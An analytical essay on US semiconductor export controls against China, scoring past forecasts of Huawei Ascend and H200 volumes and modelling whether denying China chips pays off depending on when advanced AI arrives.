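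Foreign parts could account for the whole difference. Assuming Epoch AI's mix of 910Bs and 910Cs, and that 80% of packages work, 800,000 accelerators need about 1.7 million logic dies and 6.7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC had made nearly 3 million Ascend dies by the end of 2024, and Huawei's assumed share of the foreign memory stockpile was 10.4 million stacks. On these figures, Huawei had enough of both without any dies from SMIC or HBM from CXMT.

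Kessler may have meant only the chips that SMIC could supply, and the 200,000 figure could have been about right for those. It would have been too high for accelerators made entirely in China, because Chinese companies were producing hardly any HBM. But Huawei's customers got the chips regardless of where the parts came from. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei's front company eight months before the hearing, so US officials had good reason to ask how many dies Huawei had stockpiled.

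Even with the mistake corrected, Huawei remained far behind Nvidia. In McGuire's calculation, 800,000 Ascends provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's 2025 output. Kessler's figure, a quarter as large, would have put the share at a little over 1%. Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips that year, most of them several times as powerful as an Ascend.

The error mattered much more for Chinese AI developers. The extra 600,000 accelerators amounted to up to about 470,000 H100-equivalents, if all were 910Cs. That is more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

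### The H200 forecast for 2026

Early in 2026 the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that during the year China would acquire AI computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 150,000 and 600,000. Grunewald expected about 60% of it to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Ascends made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends with dies made illegally abroad.

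Counting a B300 as 2.25 H100s, that total is 720,000 H100-equivalents, including about 430,000 H200s and 180,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made Ascends. Events look very different:

| Source | Forecast for 2026, in H100-equivalents | Estimate in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 430,000 | About 80,000 sold in one quarter, and up to 600,000 in Hong Kong |
| Ascends made in China | 180,000 | About 540,000, without the 910Cs |
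| Smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad | 110,000 | About 340,000 in 910Cs, plus an unknown number of smuggled chips |

The 80,000 figure is the earlier rough estimate based on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of reported sales. If Chinese companies make 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as Epoch AI's figures imply, H200s account for about 7% of the year's new computing power, compared with the forecast 60%. Beijing could still let in all the chips waiting in Hong Kong before the end of the year, but that would raise the share to 38%, still well below the forecast.

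The main mistake was expecting Beijing to let the chips in. Grunewald also overestimated how much the HBM shortage would limit Ascend production. Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses slower memory, accounts for about 380,000 of the Ascend total.

These errors went in opposite directions, so the forecast total was much more accurate than its parts. Before counting smuggled chips, sales of 80,000 H200s and 1.1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese makers come to about 520,000 B300-equivalents, which is within Grunewald's range. The forecast also left out rented chips, which can be as useful to a developer as chips it owns. Grunewald thought one cluster in Southeast Asia, which Oracle runs for ByteDance, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer.

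Nvidia's forecast of its own sales was no more accurate. In late August it had shipped the first H200s to China but still forecast no data center revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of chips there in the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia probably left these sales out of its guidance mainly as a precaution, because they depended on permission from two governments.

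### Where the errors fall

The table collects the forecasts that can be scored and the main ones still open. Most of the outcomes are themselves estimates.

| Forecast or target | Who and when | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm mass production by 2020 | Beijing, 2015 | Small volumes by 2019 | Roughly met |
| 70% chip self-sufficiency by 2025 | Beijing, 2015, as usually quoted | 18% to about 51% | 19 to 52 points too high |
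| 30% domestic equipment by 2025 | Beijing, as usually quoted | 35% of machines, 21–23% of spending | 5 points too low or 7–9 too high |
| Domestic immersion machines before 2025 | Beijing, 2015 | Production reported July 2026 | At least 18 months too early |
| Domestic EUV machines before 2030 | Beijing, 2015 | Prototype only | Open |
| 19.4% of chips made in China in 2025 | IC Insights, January 2021 | 18.4% | 1 point too high |
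| At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | Commerce Department, June 2025 | 800,000 | Too low by a factor of 4 |
| 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 800,000 | Under 1% |
| SMIC capacity of 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Under 20,000 for all of China, by Nikkei's count | Possibly too high by a factor of 2 or more |
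| Huawei at 2% to 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 | McGuire, December 2025 | 3.8% | Within range |
| H200s 60% of China's new computing power in 2026 | Grunewald, early 2026 | About 7%, or 38% with Hong Kong | 22 to 53 points too high |
| No Chinese data center revenue, August to October 2026 | Nvidia, August 2026 | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion too low |
| 70% self-sufficiency by 2028 | Attributed to Ren Zhengfei | | Open, measure unclear |
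| 80% self-sufficiency by 2030 | 13 Chinese chip executives, 2026 | | Open, measure unclear |

These cases are a small sample, and people remember surprising forecast failures more than accurate forecasts. They still suggest that outsiders tend to expect China's first working version of a technology later than it arrives, and that forecasts of volume production tend to be too optimistic. SMIC's 7 nm phone chip and the EUV prototype came as surprises. The 70% target, the immersion machines and probably SMIC's wafer capacity fell short or came late. Chinese HBM is following the same pattern, with samples in 2025 but no volume production by late November 2026.

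Huawei's 2025 output is the big exception, a case of volume production that officials badly underestimated. But like SMIC's 7 nm chips and the EUV prototype, Huawei's 2025 Ascends depended on foreign machines or parts. In each case, outsiders seem to have paid too little attention to the foreign technology China already had. These surprises are weaker evidence of how fast China can replace that technology. Huawei's memory stockpile lasted about a year and a half, while SMIC can use its lithography machines for as long as it can maintain them.

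Forecasts of shares and ratios have held up better than forecasts of quantities, partly because errors can cancel out, as they did for IC Insights. Huawei also produces so much less computing power than Nvidia that even a large forecasting error would leave it far behind. If Epoch AI's projection for 2028 is as far off as Kessler's was for 2025, Huawei, using Chinese HBM, would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia instead of 1%. That difference would still matter a great deal within China.

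Some of the best-known predictions are too vague to test. According to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026), Huawei's founder told the New York Times in October 2026 that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. He gave no date and did not say whether he meant quality, output or market share. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* is more pessimistic but equally vague, calling China "still decades away" from matching the world industry's capabilities.

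The newer targets have dates but, like the old one, are poorly defined. Press reports attribute to Ren a goal of 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, and FACTA's *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」／28年までに内製化70％の国家戦略* (2026), an article in a Japanese business magazine, describes the same figure as national strategy. The executives' goal of 80% by 2030 appears in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030, Eyes Domestic 7nm Line* (2026). Neither figure means much unless it is clear whether it covers chips or tools, counts units or spending, and includes foreign-owned factories. Three counts of the 2025 result range from 18% to about 51%, so officials in 2028 will probably be able to choose a favorable one.

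## Does denial pay if advanced AI is near, or far off?

Whether the controls' benefits outweigh their long-term drawbacks depends partly on when computing power will matter most. The argument linking export controls to AI timelines has three premises. The first is that controls reduce China's computing power now. The second is that they lead China to build a chip industry that will eventually be larger than it would have been without them. The third is that a lead in computing power is most valuable when AI becomes decisive, for example by replacing the best human researchers or transforming military power.

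If all three are true, the controls may eventually leave China with more computing power than it would have had without them. Denial helps the US if AI becomes decisive before that happens, but may backfire if it does so afterward.

### Who makes the argument

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for denying China chips if advanced AI is near. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips, because developers spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

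If China could also get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have advanced AI, and Amodei feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. Without them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He thought their lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI. Smuggling did not change his view, because $1 billion worth of chips is much easier to hide than $10 billion or $100 billion worth.

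Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in the controls. His test of "millions of chips" is also hard to apply. For example, the 4.6 million accelerators that CSIS projected for China at the end of 2025 included 1.9 million H20s and similar weakened chips.

Others accept the same reasoning but worry more about the long term. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), treats AI timelines as the most important factor in choosing a policy. It quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said in February 2025 that the restrictions would help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term".

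The brief contrasts Amodei with Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who thinks denying China chips creates competitors in an industry the United States dominates. If the big advances in AI take ten years or more, China will probably have its own chips by then. But Thompson would tighten the controls on chipmaking tools, because he doubts SMIC can advance much further without Chinese EUV machines. Khan proposed something similar in 2021.

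Thompson also points to a drawback of the controls that has little to do with AI. As long as Chinese companies buy chips from TSMC, a war over Taiwan would cut off their supply. Controls that end those purchases remove one of Beijing's reasons to avoid a war.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) explicitly ties its case for selling chips to how far off superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) is. It cites an article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who argued that the United States should tighten controls on the whole supply chain if superintelligence is achievable and China is racing toward it. Brookings accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close, but argued in February 2026 that AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall".

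AI progress has since contradicted the premise of a plateau. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's newest model had set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, with a score above the earlier trend. The Brookings argument for selling more chips therefore loses its main support, although its commercial points remain.

Some critics of denial give no date for advanced AI. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, accepts that the chip controls hurt China in the short term but concludes that, in the long term, most such embargoes mainly divide world markets and encourage rival industries. Denial may have those long-term effects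 and still be worthwhile if the next few years decide the outcome.

### Controls that bind late, or under any timeline

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls will hurt China most around 2030. If so, they would do little to stop China from training advanced AI in 2027, the case in which Amodei thinks they matter most. CSIS thinks China can keep up even as American clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 processors, but not once a single model needs millions. The controls would therefore work best after Chinese developers can no longer gather enough chips and before Chinese factories can make enough.

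But chips are needed to run models as well as to train them. Patel argues that the economic and military benefits come from running a model on a large scale. In the same interview, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says that effective controls would greatly reduce how much AI China can run. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match the best American model in 2027 and still be able to run far fewer tasks than its American rivals.

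CSIS expects a limit in 2030 but also describes how China might escape it. Chinese developers are reportedly already training models across several data centers, and they could invest in methods that need less computing power. CSIS thinks Beijing would try to hide any breakthrough, so Washington might not learn of it for a year or two.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chip policy matters little on either timeline. If advanced AI comes soon, governments have no time to change where the chips are. If AI develops gradually, its benefits go to whoever uses it best, and companies will find ways to move chips to wherever they are most profitable. The post treats a ban as roughly equivalent to a large tax.

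The post also argues that cheap electricity could make up for inefficient Chinese chips. This is doubtful because electricity is a small part of the cost. An H200 uses about 700 watts, so running it all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $600, while the chip costs around $30,000.

Peter, a commenter who works on chip export policy, replied that the controls matter a great deal if advanced AI arrives between 2025 and 2035, and might still help afterward. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents with ten times the computing power. He compared the controls to the sanctions on Russian oil, which have forced Russia to sell at a discount of roughly $15 to $20 a barrel but have not stopped the trade.

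Erich Grunewald went further, arguing that export controls could affect China's access to computing power well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. The post's author then added a note accepting that the controls would probably matter, though he still expected Chinese investment to overtake Western production if AI's takeoff came after 2035. Grunewald questioned that expectation too, citing an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

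### A model of two paths

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that without controls China would always have 20% as much computing power as its rival. With controls it starts at 4%, all of it from domestic chips, and this share grows at a continuous rate g a year. After t years, China's share under the controls is

4% × e^(gt)

It reaches 20% when e^(gt) = 5, so the two paths cross after ln(5)/g years. That is 8 years if g is 0.2 (growth of about 22% a year) and 4 years if g is 0.4 (about 49% a year).

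This version assumes that China's own chip industry would never have gained on its rival without the controls. Beijing had planned to build up the industry since 2014, so that is unlikely. Now suppose that the 20% consists of imports worth 16% of the rival's computing power and domestic chips worth 4%. Imports stay at 16%, while the domestic share grows at a rate h without controls and g with them. The paths cross when

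4e^(gt) = 16 + 4e^(ht)

| Growth with controls | No domestic growth without controls | Half as fast without controls | Just as fast without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.2 | 8.0 years | 9.4 years | Never |
| g = 0.4 | 4.0 years | 4.7 years | Never |

In this model, the controls can backfire only if they make China's domestic chip output grow faster than it otherwise would. If they do not change that growth, China is permanently short of the imports it lost. If they slow it, as Allen thinks they may have slowed the toolmakers, the shortfall grows.

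The result also depends on how much Beijing would have let its companies import. Its treatment of the H200 suggests that it might eventually have restricted foreign chips. If imports equaled only 8% of the rival's computing power instead of 16%, the paths in the 4.7-year case would cross after 3.5 years, because the controls would deny China less.

The starting share of 4% happens to be close to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Epoch AI expects that share to fall to about 1% in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and makes no accelerators with slower memory. From there, Huawei would need ln(20)/g years to reach 20%. It would get there in about 2035 if g is 0.4 and 2043 if g is 0.2.

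Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 gives a much earlier date. If Huawei's share rose from 4% in 2026 to 15% in 2030, g would be about 0.33 and the share would reach 20% in 2031. This overstates Huawei's share, because the optimistic case compares Huawei's 2030 output with Nvidia's 2028 output. The model also leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which from the start reduce how much the controls deny China.

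### How well the assumptions hold

The hardest assumption to check is that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. Evidence from toolmakers suggests that the controls made Chinese factories adopt domestic tools sooner, but it is much weaker on whether the controls made those tools better. Nobody can measure g and h separately, because only the path with controls has happened.

The model also makes catching up look easier than it is, because it measures China's share of a fast-growing total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to roughly quadruple between 2026 and 2028. If Nvidia grows that fast, Chinese output would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for g to reach 0.2, and by about 3.1 for 0.4.

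Nvidia cannot keep quadrupling its output every two years, and a stall in AI progress would probably slow its growth because American companies would buy fewer new chips. China could then catch up more easily. The crossing is therefore likely to come early if advanced AI is far off, which makes denial look worse on long timelines than it does in the model with g held constant.

#### Chips that age

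The chips China gets or is denied today will not matter for long. At the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's chips, in two years a chip bought now would be about 38% as fast as a new one, and in ten years less than 1% as fast. An H200 sold to China in 2026 could still be useful in 2028, but by 2036 hardly anyone would want to run it.

If advanced AI is far off, selling chips now would add almost nothing to China's computing power in ten years, while selling chipmaking tools would help it build factories that would still be running then. This supports Thompson's and Khan's position. If advanced AI is two years away, chips sold today would matter more than tools, because a new factory might not be finished in time. Chinese developers can also use today's chips to gain customers, money and experience, which outlast the chips.

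Fast progress also makes stockpiling less useful. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that state-of-the-art AI chips are hard to stockpile and make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. Companies can stockpile some components in huge numbers, such as China's 13 million stacks of HBM, but even those lasted Huawei less than two years.

#### Controls that Washington can renew

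A fixed limit on chip exports becomes stricter over time if Nvidia's chips keep improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the recent loosening of US rules reduces the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If the limit then stayed fixed and Nvidia's chips kept doubling in speed every 1.43 years, the gap would return to 23.6 times in about four years. Washington can therefore sell China better chips now without permanently giving up the gap, provided it resists pressure to keep raising the limit. In the 1990s it gave in to such pressure and repeatedly raised the performance threshold for computer exports.

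The US government can also add new controls when old ones weaken. In the model, a new control that halves China's share delays the crossing by ln(2)/g years, or 3.5 years if g is 0.2 and 1.7 years if g is 0.4. The 2024 HBM ban was a control of this kind, and the MATCH Act would be another.

But each new control has to target something that China still has to import, and fewer such things remain over time. New restrictions may also raise g by alarming more companies. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that an average of 10 Chinese companies a year were added to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, compared with 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Companies not yet on the list can see that they may be next.

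### When stricter controls backfire

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of how export controls can backfire, including one that Yoon and colleagues published in 2026 in *IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management*. According to the summary in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), very strict controls can speed up innovation in the rival country, while very loose ones let evasion continue. The best policy in the model combines carefully chosen enforcement with compliance costs that the regulated companies can bear.

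In the model, export controls are a game in which each side's best choice depends on how the other will respond. This result depends on the assumptions that the rival innovates more as controls get stricter, and that stricter enforcement reduces evasion but raises companies' costs.

An invented formula, which is not Yoon and colleagues' own, shows how a middle level of strictness can come out best. Let s run from 0 for free trade to 1 for complete denial, and let the value of the controls be

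V = 100s − Bs²

The first term is the benefit of denying the rival computing power. The second is the harm from the extra industry the rival builds in response, which rises faster than strictness. If B is 80, the best strictness is s = 0.625, which gives a value of about 31, while complete denial gives only 20. If B is 30, complete denial is best and gives 70.

The size of B depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it is close, the extra factories China builds for the 2030s matter less, so B is small and strict controls are best. A looser policy is better if advanced AI is decades away, because B is then large. A government that expects advanced AI soon could therefore fully accept Yoon and colleagues' result and still choose the strictest possible controls.

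The assumption about the rival's response is questionable. YMTC, for example, began replacing American tools before any significant controls applied to it. If Chinese companies react mainly to what Washington might do later, loosening controls today will not reassure them much. They would still replace many of their American tools, and Washington would lose some of the benefit of denial.

A single measure of strictness also leaves out large differences between products. China has made far more progress in etching than in lithography, so the same extra effort produces a substitute for etching tools much sooner than one for lithography tools.

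*A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) describes another way for controls to backfire. When a government cuts off a rival's industry at a chokepoint, less productive companies enter the market because customers can no longer buy from the best ones. Unless nearly all existing and new suppliers cooperate with the sanction, it helps foreign companies and harms domestic ones.

Park's account fits the crowded Chinese market for chipmaking tools better than it fits EUV, where it does badly because only one company makes EUV machines and that company's government cooperates with Washington. Park's model is therefore a reason to concentrate controls on products with very few possible suppliers.

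Denial could also make it harder to regulate AI through its hardware. Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that cutting China off could eventually produce a wholly separate supply chain, which rules built into Western chips would not cover. Ansari estimates that advanced chipmaking will have spread too widely for such rules to work by 2032 in a pessimistic case, or by 2036 in an optimistic one. Some of the necessary technology, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, would take five and a half to eight years to develop and install widely. That technology would come too late if advanced AI arrives in 2027, and a separate Chinese supply chain could make it useless if advanced AI takes much longer.

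### Current timelines and China's dates

Many recent forecasts have advanced AI arriving before China reaches its main chip manufacturing milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI development a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

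| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best AI researchers, by the AI Futures Project's forecast | 2027 |
| HBM shortage eases, by Epoch AI's forecast | 2028 |
| First working chips from a Chinese EUV machine | 2028 target; 2030 more realistic |
| First Ascend with stacked logic dies | 2030 |
| Huawei's target of 400 million transistors per square millimeter, using stacked dies | 2031 |
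| Advanced chipmaking too widespread to govern AI through chips, by Ansari's estimate | 2032 to 2036 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, Chinese chipmakers will still be short of HBM and have no EUV production when advanced AI arrives. Even on China's own schedule, its new technology would come too late. The dates in that schedule are only for first products or targets, and volume production usually comes later.

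The case for denial would be less clear if advanced AI arrived around 2030. China might have enough HBM by then, but it would probably be making only its first EUV chips, if any. By the late 2030s, it could have had years to expand production of all these technologies, and the case for denial would depend on whether the United States had found new chokepoints.

A year earlier, members of the group had given later dates. In the 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grunewald cited median dates for superhuman AI programmers of 2029 from Daniel Kokotajlo and the early 2030s from Eli Lifland. Some people outside the group also expect a later arrival, though few advocates of a long timeline name a year. Lambert guessed 2030 or slightly later for the kind of AI Amodei described, because he thought company leaders had their own incentives to name early dates. In October 2026, *The Free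 Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI within two to three years. ICLE's long scenario starts at ten years.

Short timelines also limit what new controls can achieve. Grunewald estimated that changes made in 2025 could begin to affect Chinese AI models in 2027 if they covered chips, and around 2030 if they covered chipmaking tools. With the same delays, a restriction adopted in December 2026 could begin to affect models in about 2028 for chips and 2031 for tools. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, the older controls on EUV and HBM will matter much more than the MATCH Act, which would matter most if advanced AI arrives in the early or middle 2030s.

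A government does not have to be sure of the date to choose a policy. Let p be the probability that AI becomes decisive before the paths cross, G the benefit of denial in that case, and C its cost if AI comes later. Denial pays on average if

p × G > (1 − p) × C

If the benefit equals the cost, p has to be more than 50% for denial to pay. If the benefit is three times the cost, p only has to be more than 25%. People who believe advanced AI would give its owner lasting power over everyone else therefore favor denial even at a fairly low probability. Those who expect AI to be more like an ordinary industrial technology will see a smaller benefit, and may oppose strict controls even if they agree about when advanced AI will arrive.

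### How long a lead has to last

Whether the controls last long enough depends on both when advanced AI arrives and how long the United States needs its lead after that. If advanced AI arrives in 2027 and the controls reduce China's computing power until 2034, they will have done so for the first seven years of advanced AI. That would be plenty if the outcome is decided in two years, but not if economies and armies take 20 years to reorganize around the technology.

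Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether a world in which only the United States and its allies had such AI would last. His case depends on AI speeding up its own development, so that a company a few months ahead pulls further ahead. Peter thinks a lead of two or three years in computing power could be decisive even without a sudden takeoff, because better AI would help the leader design better chips and data centers.

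The delay to any particular Chinese model could be shorter than that. Amodei guessed in his essay that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. If that drop comes mostly from better methods, a developer with only a fifth of the computing power it needs would have to wait ln(5)/ln(4) years, or about 14 months, before it could train the model. It would wait less if it could also buy more chips. For comparison, he judged that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older.

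Fourteen months could be crucial if AI research is accelerating and almost irrelevant if it is not. But even after the Chinese developer had caught up in quality, the chip shortage would limit it to running far fewer copies of its model. That limit would affect the economic and military value of AI for as long as the compute gap lasts.

When the paths cross at 20% in the model, the United States still has five times as much computing power as China. With no change in the growth rates, China would catch up about 8 years from the start if g is 0.4, and about 16 if g is 0.2. If a fivefold lead is enough for American purposes, the controls were not needed to secure it. They matter for the outcome only if holding China to 4% achieves something that holding it to 20% would not.

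Advanced AI could also speed up chip development in both countries. American companies might use it to design better accelerators and run their factories more efficiently, which would widen the gap. Chinese engineers could use their own models or foreign ones to work on the mirrors, light sources and yields that have held them back. Forecasts that put Chinese EUV production in the 2030s mostly assume that people will do this work at the usual pace, so if advanced AI arrives early, it could also bring the crossing date forward.
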